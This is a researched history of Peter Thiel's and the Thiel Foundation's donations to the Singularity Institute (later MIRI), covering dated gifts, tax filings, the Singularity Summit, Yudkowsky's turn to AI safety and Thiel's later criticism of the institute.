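# Peter Thiel, the Thiel Foundation and the early funding of the Singularity Institute

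## Thiel, his foundation and the Singularity Institute

Peter Thiel is an American investor who gave money to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small California charity renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The institute was one of the first organisations to work full time on how to make a machine smarter than people without it harming them. Its original name refers to the singularity, a supposed point at which such machines bring about runaway technological change. Thiel gave from the winter of 2005–06 until around 2015, at first in his own name and later through the Thiel Foundation. The institute lists $1,627,000 from the foundation. Thiel has since turned against the institute and AI safety, the wider work of keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm.

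In 2005 Thiel was in his late thirties and already rich. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Peter Thiel*, he was born in Germany, graduated from Stanford, earned a law degree there, clerked for an appeals court and traded derivatives for Credit Suisse before going into business for himself. Wiener (2021), in *What Is It About Peter Thiel?*, recounts that he then co-founded PayPal, the online payment company that eBay bought in 2002, and became the first outside investor in Facebook. By the time of the first gift he was also running Clarium Capital, a hedge fund that bet on global financial markets.

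### The Thiel Foundation

The foundation began at almost the same time as Thiel's support for the institute. Grantable's *The Thiel Foundation* says it was established in 2005, and the tax returns in ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* go back to that year. InfluenceWatch's *The Thiel Foundation* gives 2006, probably because the foundation received its tax exemption on May 1 of that year.

A private foundation is a charity funded by one person or family. Money Thiel gives to his foundation no longer belongs to him, and he can claim a tax deduction for it. In exchange, US law requires the foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets each year and file a public return, Form 990-PF, that lists every grant. Personal gifts carry neither requirement. Charities report their large donors to the tax authorities but may keep the names out of the public copy, so outsiders learn of a personal gift only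 if the giver or the recipient mentions it. A venture fund, by contrast, buys part of a company and hopes to sell it at a profit, but the Singularity Institute had no shares to buy.

The foundation holds stakes in companies, which can confuse a reader of its tax returns. Siviq's *The Thiel Foundation* reproduces data from the latest return, for 2024, which the foundation's president signed in November 2025. The foundation had $45.2 million in assets, of which $42.8 million was in investments, including $8.8 million in Opus 12, a company that makes chemicals from carbon dioxide. The charity keeps any profit on these stakes.

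For most of its life the foundation has had no large endowment and has depended on new contributions. At the end of 2011, by ProPublica's figures, it owed about $700,000 more than it owned. In 2012 it received $35.1 million in contributions and spent $11.0 million on its charitable work. Contributions fell from $4 million in 2023 to nothing in 2024, as Shipov notes in *Peter Thiel's Foundation Directed Its $45 Million Portfolio Into Many Companies*. Thiel remains chairman and works two hours a week in the role, according to the 2024 return. It is therefore reasonable to read the foundation's grants as Thiel's own choices in a broad sense, though staff ran the programmes day to day.

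The best known of those programmes is the Thiel Fellowship, which originally paid young people $100,000 to skip college. Martins (2026) writes in *Permission to Think For Yourself* that Thiel and three associates came up with the idea on a flight to San Francisco in 2010, the day before Thiel announced it on stage. They called it "the anti-Rhodes scholarship". Two of the associates, Jonathan Cain and Jim O'Neill, have held senior posts at the foundation. Early fellows include Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

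Breakout Labs, which announced its first grants in April 2012, paid for early scientific research that was too speculative for investors and too odd for the usual science funders. It reflected Thiel's long-held view that technology outside computing has stalled. Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) quotes him on forty years of "enormous progress in the world of bits" and much less in "the world of atoms". An investment firm, Breakout Ventures, later succeeded the programme.

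Imitatio, the third programme, supports work on René Girard, a Stanford professor whose "mimetic theory" holds that imitation is the basic mechanism of human behaviour and that people want things because they see others wanting them. InfluenceWatch notes that Girard influenced Thiel when Thiel was a student. Thiel also gave to outside groups. doc.surf's *Thiel Foundation*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists the Singularity Institute alongside the Methuselah Foundation, which works against ageing, and the Seasteading Institute, which wants to found self-governing communities on platforms at sea and received a pledge in April 2008. Among the groups Thiel funded in those years, the Singularity Institute was one of several small ones with very large ambitions and few other rich backers.

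The foundation's recent grants look rather different. It reported paying $3,012,338 in grants in 2024, and Grantable itemises 12 of them, worth $1,012,338. The largest, $426,775, went to DonorsTrust, which passes donors' money on to other charities. Ten of the 12, worth $570,563, were for Imitatio, and Kindora's *The Thiel Foundation* names the individuals among the recipients, such as the theologian James Alison and the Girard scholar Benoît Chantre. None of the 12 recipients is an AI safety organisation. The remaining grants, worth exactly $2,000,000, have no named recipient. This money could plausibly have gone to the Fellowship, but this is a guess based on the round figure. The foundation made more than two dozen Fellowship grants in 2023, most of them $50,000, and the itemised list for 2024 has none.

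### An institute to hurry superhuman AI

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on July 27, 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Atkinses funded it, and Yudkowsky, who was 20 and self-taught, supplied its programme. He had been writing about the singularity since he was 17, had published a first design for a superhuman AI, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in 1998, and had posted "The Plan to Singularity" on January 1, 2000. The founders wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI.

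The institute's stated mission is weak evidence that its founders had safety in mind in July 2000. Timelines gives the mission for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and "Friendly", with a capital, was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to be good for people. But the wording comes from the institute's tax returns, and a charity files its first return only after its first accounting year ends. Yudkowsky's own recollections suggest that safety was not part of the original plan.

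### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Those recollections are in autobiographical essays from 2008, in which Yudkowsky refers to his younger selves by year. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, reprinted on the site Read the Sequences, he writes that "Eliezer1997" believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people do. On that view, nobody needed to design the machine's morality; they only needed to build the machine.

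The young Yudkowsky also had an argument that was meant to hold even for someone who doubted this, described in another of the essays on Read the Sequences. He did not know whether life had any meaning. If it did, he reasoned, a superintelligence would discover that meaning and act on it, and the world would gain enormously. If it did not, no outcome would be better or worse than any other, even one in which the AI killed everybody. Building the AI could therefore do good but no harm.

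The argument goes easily into symbols. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and *V* the gain from a superintelligence that acts on it. The expected gain from building one is

*pV* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*,

which is positive for any *p* above zero, however small. The possibility that nothing matters drops out of the sum, and with it any reason to wait.

Yudkowsky later located the flaw in an assumption that he had never examined. He had equated what is right with what any mind whatever would find compelling. These are separate claims, and separating them opens a possibility that the argument had left out: some things do matter, and a very intelligent machine is not moved by them. Let *q* be the probability that a superintelligence would be moved by what matters, and *L* the loss if it is not. The expected gain becomes

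*p*[*qV* − (1 − *q*)*L*],

and its sign now depends on *q*. If *L* is the death of everyone, *q* has to be high before building looks sensible, and the old argument gives no reason to think that it is.

There is good reason to think an AI is unlikely to be benevolent unless somebody works to make it so. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at finding means to an end, and it does not determine what the end is. People share a rough moral sense because they have similar brains. A machine built differently would not inherit that sense, so whatever it cares about has to come from its designers, on purpose or by accident. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design published by the institute, emphasizes the differences between human and AI psychology and the fact that they depend partly on design decisions. Whether the new mind would be "safe or uncaring,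 helpful or hostile" was therefore an engineering question.

Yudkowsky's views changed gradually, and the date of the change depends on what one counts. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how he began working full time in 2000 on how to give an AI a morality, for reasons he later thought irrelevant. In 2001 he still had not admitted that his earlier view was wrong in any important way. He saw Friendly AI as a precaution for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless and the machine found no purpose of its own. He later thought this had made it easier to abandon his earlier view, because he could concede a 10% chance that he had been mistaken, then 20%, without ever having to give up the whole position at once.

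Yudkowsky's actions changed sooner than the views he acknowledged. The institute released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* on April 18, 2001, and version 1.0 on June 15, less than eleven months after its founding. By March 2002 Yudkowsky was running the "AI box" experiment, in which he played an AI that could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper and tried to talk the gatekeeper into letting it out. He succeeded on the first attempt. Someone who still trusted a superintelligence to do right unprompted would not have staged that demonstration. According to Timelines, the full change of view took place from 2000 to 2003. The last part of it, as Yudkowsky (2008) describes it in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, was less about AI than about the world in general. It was the realization that nature can kill a person even if they have an argument that their course is the best available.

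The institute had made safety its declared aim by the middle of 2001, and its chief thinker had abandoned the old view by about 2003. Thiel made his first gift in December 2005, so he was not funding the original plan of getting to superhuman AI as fast as possible and trusting it to be good.

The institute still planned to build a superhuman AI. In July 2001 it launched its own programming language, Flare, to help with the work, but it dropped the project in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told his mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". A year later, his paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposed that a Friendly AI should aim at, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. By 2005 the institute still meant to create a superhuman AI itself, and had come to regard making it safe as the hard part. This matters for any later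 claim about what Thiel was backing, because someone keen on technological progress and someone afraid of it could each have found a reason to give.

### A dinner in 2005

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, which brought Yudkowsky closer to Silicon Valley's investors. He met Thiel that year at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, a Bay Area nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology and other far-reaching technologies. Yudkowsky already knew that circle. Five years earlier, he had rushed to release a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in time for a Foresight gathering.

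The journalist Keach Hagey recounts the dinner in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's Sam Altman that Wired excerpted. The account includes an exchange about the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know, so nobody can expect to beat the market except by luck or by taking more risk. The subject was a pointed one for Thiel, since a hedge fund like Clarium earns its fees only if the hypothesis is at least sometimes false. Yudkowsky came to see Thiel as a mentor.

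Hagey published this account of a dinner conversation twenty years after the event, so its details deserve some caution. The order of events is more certain. Thiel and Yudkowsky met in 2005, and on December 20 of that year the institute opened a fundraising drive in which Thiel matched other people's donations. Timelines credits the match to Thiel personally, and the Thiel Foundation did not get its tax exemption until four months later.

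## What the public records show about the money and the Summit

### The gifts with a date

In the drive that opened in December 2005, Thiel matched other donors' gifts dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. Timelines gives the closing date as February 19, 2006. Other donors gave the full $100,000, so the institute raised $200,000. Thiel joined its board of advisors six days before the drive closed.

Accounts differ on how much Thiel contributed to the next drive, a $400,000 challenge that the institute launched in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* names Thiel as the backer, and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* describes him as funding the whole match. The institute's announcement, which Fight Aging! quotes, suggests that he funded about half. The institute thanks its "matching fund donors", in the plural,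 and one donor pledges $200,000, plus a further $50,000 if half of the challenge is matched within 45 days. Fight Aging! does not name this donor, but the pledge is most likely Thiel's because he is the only backer either site names.

Thiel seems to have paid less than $200,000, at least in 2007. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader with no ties to the institute, went through its tax returns to decide whether to donate. His *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) lists $125,000 from Thiel for that year, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. A matching donor owes money only as other people give, so the gap could mean that the drive fell short, or that Thiel made a further payment in 2008. Either way, the $400,000 figure overstates Thiel's gift.

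Reinhart's study is friendly to the institute and ends with a decision to give. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Reinhart with $50,050. But the figures for 2007 can be checked against the institute's return for 2009, which disclosed large gifts going back to 2006, as Reinhart notes in an earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising*. The exception is Thiel's gift for 2006, for which Reinhart relied on the institute's word.

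The Thiel Foundation first appears in the public record in December 2010, with an evening called "Breakthrough Philanthropy" at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts. Eight organisations, including the Singularity Institute, had about five minutes each to present themselves to Thiel's wealthy friends. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*, the foundation promised to match whatever the guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organisation per guest. Xconomy's reporter estimated that 200 people attended, so the foundation would have paid at most $1.6 million across the eight groups. The institute would have received its maximum of $200,000 only if every guest had given it at least $1,000, so the actual payment was probably much smaller.

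Two months later Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, interviewed the institute's staff. They estimated that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel (Karnofsky, 2011). That $250,000 may include the December match, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

The best evidence for any single gift is the Thiel Foundation's tax return for 2014, *Form 990-PF* (2015), which lists a $250,000 "general grant" to MIRI. This was about 3% of the $7.96 million in grants that the foundation paid that year, and the fifth-largest sum it gave to a US charity. The SENS Foundation, which works on ageing, received $600,000, and Leverage Research received $400,000.

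| Date | Gift | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2005 – February 2006 | Thiel's match of other people's donations | $100,000 | Timelines |
| 2007 | Thiel's gift, probably towards a pledge of $200,000 | $125,000 | Reinhart |
| December 2010 | Thiel Foundation's match for guests at its event | At most about $200,000 | Xconomy |
| Year to February 2011 | Thiel's support, possibly including the December match | $250,000 | Karnofsky |
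| 2014 | Thiel Foundation's general grant | $250,000 | The Thiel Foundation |

Leaving out the December 2010 match, to avoid counting it twice, the sums in the table come to $725,000.

### How much the institute depended on Thiel

Thiel supplied a large share of the institute's income, but not most of it in any year with usable figures. In 2007, Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell gave a total of $323,000, which by Reinhart's account was the larger part of the institute's donations. If "the larger part" means anything over half, Thiel supplied between 19% and 39% of the donations that year.

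The staff estimated Thiel's share at between 36% and 50% for the year to February 2011. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, later told Karnofsky that gross receipts had been $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher in 2010, so $250,000 would be less than 40% of the 2010 total.

The institute still depended on that money to cover its spending, which was around $500,000 a year. Without Thiel, it would have taken in between $250,000 and $450,000. It had little in reserve. Reinhart found that its assets would not cover a year's spending, and it had reported the theft of $118,803 in 2009. Even so, the staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money but expected to need it later, when a project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year.

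By 2014 the institute depended less on the Thiel Foundation. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* places the institute among nonprofits with incomes of $1 million to $5 million in 2015. If its income was also at least $1 million in 2014, the foundation's grant made up at most a quarter of it.

### The public support test

US tax law gave the institute a separate reason to worry about relying on one rich man. To remain a public charity, rather than become a private foundation with tighter rules and less generous tax treatment for its donors, it had to show that enough of its money came from the public. The calculation covers several years at once. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of everything the charity received in that period. If *T* is the total and *g*ᵢ is what donor *i* gave, the public share is

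(1/*T*) × Σ min(*g*ᵢ, 0.02*T*).

A charity passes outright if the share is at least one third. If the share is between 10% and one third, the charity can still qualify with other evidence that it serves the public and seeks its support.

Suppose a charity receives $2 million over the period, $1.4 million of it from one donor and $600,000 from small donors who each give less than $40,000. The small gifts count in full, but only $40,000 of the large donor's money counts. The public share is therefore $640,000 out of $2 million, or 32%, just short of a third.

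Suppose the large donor now offers another $200,000. If it is a plain gift, the total rises to $2.2 million but public support rises only to $644,000, so the share falls to 29%. If it is a match that draws in $200,000 of new small donations, the total rises to $2.4 million and public support to $848,000, which is 35%, and the charity passes. A large donor who wants to give more to a charity near the threshold therefore helps it more by matching other donations.

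The institute knew it was short of public support. During a fundraising drive in the summer of 2011, someone posted a passage, apparently from the institute's own appeal, in which it told donors about the shortage. The passage may be older than the posting, because it describes a four-year measuring period, and the US tax authorities had moved to five years in 2008.

No document shows that this is why Thiel gave by matching, though the arithmetic fits and the dates might too. Charities often use matches simply because they persuade people to give. The institute also used them with other donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans backed a $125,000 challenge that began on December 21, 2010, while the Thiel Foundation's offer was still open. Nothing in the foundation's return suggests that the $250,000 it gave in 2014 depended on anyone else's giving.

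### What the $1,627,000 includes

MIRI's figure for the Thiel Foundation is more than twice the sum of the dated gifts. The figure is the same in the November 2021 and April 30, 2026 versions of MIRI's *Top Contributors* list.

It is unclear whether the figure includes what Thiel gave in his own name. Neither list has an entry for Peter Thiel, although his gifts of 2006 and 2007 were far above the $5,000 threshold. MIRI may have counted them in the foundation's total, since he gave through both. But his absence is weak evidence that it did, because the lists cover only people who wish to appear and leave out other large early donors, including the Atkinses, who paid for the institute at the start, and Zahra.

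If the total covers every gift, $902,000 of it is undated. If it leaves out the gifts of 2006 and 2007, $1,127,000 is undated. Most of this money probably came in 2008, 2009 and 2011 to 2013. Spread over those five years, it would average between $180,000 and $225,000 a year, close to the gifts before and after, so the official total is at least plausible. Readers can check this against the foundation's returns for those years.

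MIRI's totals for recent donors include "matching funds leveraged", which presumably means money that a donor's gift brought in from someone else. Its list of past donors, which includes the Thiel Foundation, has no such note. If MIRI applied the same rule there, part of the $1,627,000 may have come from other people. The $100,000 that others gave in the first challenge is an obvious candidate, although it is hard to say which side's money brought in the other's.

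The comparison with later donors holds either way. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that became the institute's largest named supporter, has given $15,925,143, almost ten times the Thiel Foundation's total. A single grant it recommended in October 2017, for $3,750,000, was more than double that total. Tallinn's total of $1,631,447 is only $4,447 above the foundation's, and in 2021 he was more than half a million dollars behind it. Vitalik Buterin, who received a $29,167 fellowship payment from the foundation in 2014, has given MIRI $5,411,216.

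MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists the foundation sixth among donors of $500,000 or more, behind two anonymous investors in the Ethereum cryptocurrency. This ranking understates how important the money was when it arrived. At the institute's rate of spending in early 2011, $1,627,000 would have paid for more than three years of work. Open Philanthropy did not make its first grant to MIRI until 2016.

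### The last gift

The last substantial gift was in 2014. Timelines describes Thiel and the foundation as funding the institute "till 2015", which could mean until the start of that year or some way into it. MIRI's list of November 2021 resolves this by placing the Thiel Foundation among past donors, since it counts a donor as recent if at least $500 of the donor's support came in 2015 or later. The foundation's tax return shows $250,000 paid to MIRI during 2014. Even a cheque sent in December 2014 would have made the foundation a recent donor if MIRI had booked it in January, so a gift in 2015 is unlikely.

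### Thiel and the Singularity Summit

The Singularity Summit was the institute's public conference, and Thiel was involved from the start. Reinhart writes that the institute founded it in 2006 "in cooperation with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel". Kurzweil is an inventor whose books made the singularity famous. But Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, wrote in the 2007 announcement, "I have created the summit". Thiel was probably a co-founder in the sense of a prominent early backer, while Emerson did the organising.

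The first Summit took place on May 13, 2006, in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. The press release in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (Yudkowsky, 2006) announced a free day of talks at which Kurzweil would give the keynote and Thiel would both speak and moderate with Emerson. Some of the speakers were not believers, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who was to ask how likely it was that networks of "superminds" would eclipse people, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who joined by video from Maine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was to ask whether superintelligence would help reduce the risks to humanity's survival.

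Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, was one of the event's six co-sponsors. The others were the institute, Kurzweil's website, a design studio, a biotechnology company and a student club. This is the only Summit payment that the record ties directly to Thiel, and the press release gives no amount. Because the payment came from a business, it would not appear among the foundation's grants and may well be missing from MIRI's figure of $1,627,000.

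The second Summit was held at the Palace of Fine Arts on September 8 and 9, 2007. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) announced that Thiel would be master of ceremonies and speak on financial markets and the singularity. Tickets cost $50, which contradicts Reinhart's statement that the event was free until 2008.

Thiel may also have helped to pay for the 2007 Summit through his general support of the institute. The institute reported that the Summit cost $101,577, so at the price it charged, it would have had to sell more than 2,000 tickets to break even without sponsors. Donations probably covered some of the shortfall, and Thiel was the largest of the three big donors that year, although no record shows that any of his $125,000 went to the Summit.

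The Summit later covered its costs without a patron. Reinhart found that income from tickets and sponsors kept pace with rising costs and produced a surplus in 2010, and the staff told Karnofsky the same. The Summit moved to San Jose in 2008 and New York in 2009, returned to San Francisco in 2010, and ran again in 2011 and 2012. Thiel spoke at later Summits too. On December 6, 2012, Singularity University, a separate organisation that had also presented at Thiel's philanthropy evening, announced that it had bought the Summit from the institute.

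By the usual account, the Summit of August 2010 also led to Thiel's investment in DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, and Shane Legg, a machine learning researcher, wanted money to start a company that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who invested $2.25 million in what became DeepMind in return for shares. This was 38% more than the total his foundation is listed as giving the institute over all the years of its support, and it went to people who intended to build the kind of machine the institute was warning about. Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, the year of the foundation's last grant to MIRI.

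## What the money was for and why it stopped

### Thiel's reasons while he was giving

Thiel gave the fullest explanation of his gifts in September 2007, when Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, interviewed him between sessions of the second Singularity Summit. The magazine published the interview the next year as *Technology Is at the Center*. Thiel described the institute as "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". His rule in philanthropy was to back worthwhile causes that no market would pay for, because the benefits were spread over all of humanity and might take 20, 30 or 40 years to arrive. Companies could not wait that long, and governments and universities tended to avoid anything so unconventional. He called the institute "a great example" of such a cause, and put research on extending human life in the same category.

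This explains why Thiel gave to charity instead of investing, but not what he wanted the institute to do. He told Bailey that it would be good to make sure "the technology arc" was positive. He said people had real choices about which technologies to foster and which to treat with more care. He also wanted technology to develop faster. Bailey asked him about Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had urged people to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel replied that if virtuous people gave them up, evil people would develop them instead. He said only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone, so free countries, where he expected the work to go more safely, should "hit the accelerator really hard".

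On this view, moving faster is safer, and the institute believed something similar. Its staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that their mission was to ensure that a Friendly AI came before an unfriendly one. But the danger in Thiel's argument comes from bad people, while the institute feared the AI itself, even if its builders meant well. Hurrying does not solve that problem and may leave less time to work on it.

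Thiel was not sure that AI would be the technology to bring about the singularity. He told Reason that it might come through computers, but also through biotechnology, nanotechnology or the enhancement of human intelligence. AI might be centuries away, he said, if computer chips stopped improving at their usual pace. He declined to put a probability on any of it. He compared the singularity to a communist revolution as seen from the early 20th century, when nobody could have given the odds but people would have been wise to worry. In his speech at the same Summit, he expected either "the biggest boom ever" or the end of the world.

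He developed the pessimistic half of that idea in "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", an essay in the Hoover Institution's journal *Policy Review* (Hoover Institution, 2008). Thiel lists "murderous robots" among the ways scientists expect the world to end, along with engineered viruses and runaway global warming. He defines a "secular apocalypse" as a world in which capitalism fails, including one in which humanity destroys itself, "most likely through a runaway technological disaster". An investor cannot profit from that outcome, since there would be nothing left to buy. Thiel advises investors to ask what would have to happen for the world to survive, and which investments would then do surprisingly well. In a later passage, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization*, he urges entrepreneurs and investors to return to "hard and important problems".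 The essay is good evidence that Thiel took technological catastrophe seriously while he was giving, but only indirect evidence of why he gave to the institute, because his subject was globalization and financial bubbles.

By the 2009 Summit he was more worried about delay. He suggested there that the most dangerous outcome might be that the singularity takes too long. This fits his argument about stalled technology, which *Peter Thiel disagrees with you* (Parloff, 2014) reports he had been making since about 2008.

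Thiel came closest to endorsing the institute's own programme in its summer 2011 fundraising appeal, where the institute quoted him as interested in research on how to make AI friendly to humans rather than hostile, and as impressed by how much it did on a small budget. A speaker's biography on Southern Methodist University's website is vaguer. According to it, Thiel "works to accelerate innovation" and funds the institute's "artificial intelligence research". The biography is undated but probably comes from around the end of 2012, because it mentions a firm that Thiel co-founded that year and uses the name that the institute dropped in January 2013. "Artificial intelligence research" could mean building an AI or working out how to make one safe, and at the institute it had meant both.

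### Did Thiel share the institute's views?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. One of his complaints was that its famous supporters did not seem to agree with it. The institute thought AGI would be catastrophic by default, but Karnofsky had seen no public statement in which Thiel accepted that view. From watching Thiel speak at Summits, he had the impression that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general. He suggested that Thiel might be giving because of the Summit, or to increase interest in ambitious technology.

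The 2011 endorsement partly answers this, because Thiel singled out friendliness, a more specific interest than ambitious technology in general. Still, a person can want research on friendly AI without believing that an AI built in the ordinary way would probably kill everyone, and Thiel said nothing as a donor that commits him to the stronger belief. When the institute's staff spoke to Karnofsky in 2011, they named Thiel and Tallinn as probably their two biggest endorsers. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none, but they told no similar story about Thiel.

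Thiel's money mostly kept the institute going, whatever he intended. In early 2011 it paid its four full-time employees about $226,000 a year in total: $80,000 to Yudkowsky, $60,000 to its president, Michael Vassar, around $50,000 to Willey and $36,000 to the researcher Anna Salamon. Thiel's $250,000 would have covered all four salaries. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that it had survived long enough to hire a capable director only because it was funded anyway. That director, Luke Muehlhauser, took over in November 2011.

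### What Thiel said later

Thiel's account of how the institute changed comes from two speeches he gave years after his last gift. In the first, he mentions a post that MIRI published "in April of this year", which dates the speech to 2022. He almost certainly gave it at a Stanford conference on academic freedom, where he spoke on November 4 under the title "The End of the Future". He gave the second at the Oxford Union, a debating society, in January 2023. The blog post *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)* calls it a "confusing remake" of the Stanford speech, and the passages about the institute do match closely.

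At Stanford, Thiel said he had been "peripherally" involved with the institute in the 2000s, when its people believed that AGI would be the most important technology in history and that they had better make sure it was friendly. Around 2015, he said, he realised that they no longer seemed to be working very hard on AGI and had become more pessimistic about where it would lead. He said the institute had become something like a camp at Burning Man, the arts festival in the Nevada desert, and had gone "from transhumanist to Luddite" in 15 years, from wanting to transcend human limits to wanting to slow or stop technology. For him, MIRI's April 2022 post, in which Yudkowsky proposed that humanity should aim to die with dignity, confirmed the suspicion.

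In the Oxford version, transcribed in the blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), Thiel said the institute had started out "accelerationist", wanting faster progress but needing "to be a little bit careful". By 2015, he said, its people were no longer "pushing the AI thing as fast as before". At Stanford he had presented making AGI friendly as the institute's purpose, whereas at Oxford he reduced it to a precaution. The Stanford version describes the institute better, but the Oxford version better describes Thiel's own position in 2007, when he wanted faster progress with some care.

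In the Oxford transcript, Thiel also says that by 2015 he had "reconnected" with people. The sentence is garbled, but he may have meant that he had lost touch with the institute for a while, in which case he was comparing two visits and had not watched the change happen. Muehlhauser's comment below Karnofsky's critique gives this some support. He wrote that when he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. Thiel had joined the board of advisors in 2006, but Muehlhauser did not name the people he called.

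Thiel does not mention his donations in either passage, or connect the change he noticed with a decision to stop giving. The dates allow a connection, since the foundation's last known grant was in 2014 and a poor impression in 2015 could have prevented the next one. But Thiel was recalling events from seven or eight years earlier, and "around 2015" may be off by a year or two.

### Had the institute given up on building AGI?

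The institute's documents support part of Thiel's account. Every charity that files Form 990 must state its main purpose, and Timelines has collected the institute's wording year by year.

| Years | Mission on Form 990 | Place of building an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–06 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The whole mission |
| 2007–09 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, and support research and a research community | The first aim |
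| 2010–12 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, support research on safe AGI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology | Less direct, with theory first |
| 2013–15 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research, public awareness and advice | The last of four activities, to take up "as necessary" |

Thiel was right that the institute had once meant to build an AGI and that this aim had faded. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, became the institute's director of research in 2007, and the next year a grant from the institute helped start OpenCog, his open-source project to build an AGI. Goertzel's company, Novamente, donated software it had been developing since 2001, and Google paid for 11 interns to work on the project that summer. Thiel was one of the institute's main donors, so he was indirectly helping to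 pay for work on AGI. But Emerson left in early 2009, the institute shifted its focus away from OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

After that the institute was wary of helping anyone build AGI. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky suggested that it prove its competence by publishing or selling useful inventions, for example in speech recognition or translation. The staff were reluctant, because knowledge that helped people build AGI could make an unfriendly one more likely. Their own research dealt with more abstract problems, such as how a machine could keep rewriting its own code while keeping its original goal. They still hoped to assemble a team to build a Friendly AI one day, but they were holding back the kind of work an accelerationist would have wanted from them.

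The institute narrowed its work further under Muehlhauser. After selling the Summit and changing its name, it announced in April 2013 that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It held five workshops on logic, probability and reflection that year, each at least a week long. Nate Soares, then at Google, attended the last of them and succeeded Muehlhauser as director in June 2015. According to Timelines, Soares kept to the course Muehlhauser had set.

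In 2015 the institute's researchers were proving theorems about idealised reasoners, and someone who remembered OpenCog could fairly have said that they were not working hard on AGI. But this was already true in 2013, and largely true by 2010. Thiel or his foundation kept giving throughout, and made the 2014 grant after the institute had announced its turn to mathematics. If Thiel objected to the change at the time, he was slow to act on his objection. He may also not have noticed the change.

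The other half of his account fits the documents less well. The institute was concerned with safety before 2003, earlier than the Oxford version suggests. *Creating Friendly AI* came out four years before Thiel's first gift, and "safe" or "Friendly" appears in every mission statement up to 2012. In 2015 the institute's mission still allowed for building a superhuman AI with "humane, stable goals" if necessary, so the documents don't show that it had turned against the technology by then. The Luddite label, in Thiel's sense, suits MIRI better in its later years. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI wrote that the world needs to stop the race to superintelligence and that two of its teams were working on this. Thiel may have picked up an early form of this pessimism in private conversation in 2015, which the public documents would not record. He may also have attributed MIRI's 2022 views to the institute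 he had last funded eight years earlier.

Thiel continued to worry about whether AGI would be friendly. After a lecture on *Zero to One*, his 2014 book about startups, he answered a question by calling himself "super pro-technology in all its forms", but he also compared the arrival of AGI to aliens landing on Earth. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* quotes him as saying that the first question would be whether the aliens were friendly. At the COSM technology conference in 2021, he went further and doubted that AGI would be friendly. According to COSM, he argued that human minds are a tiny subset of all possible minds, and that a superior mind might want to turn people into dinosaurs instead of curing cancer. This is close to Yudkowsky's own argument, so the pessimism Thiel objected to was probably less about the danger itself than about how to respond to it.

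### Why the grants ended

Neither the institute nor the foundation appears to have explained publicly why the grants stopped, and no explanation from Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser or Soares has been found. Thiel's speeches are the closest thing to a first-hand account, and the kind of disappointment he describes in them is a reasonable guess at the cause. Every other explanation is also a guess, though the dates make some of them less likely.

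The sale of the Summit is one of the weaker explanations for why the funding stopped. If Thiel had been giving mainly for the Summit, as Karnofsky suspected, he would have had little reason to continue after December 2012, but his foundation made a grant in 2014.

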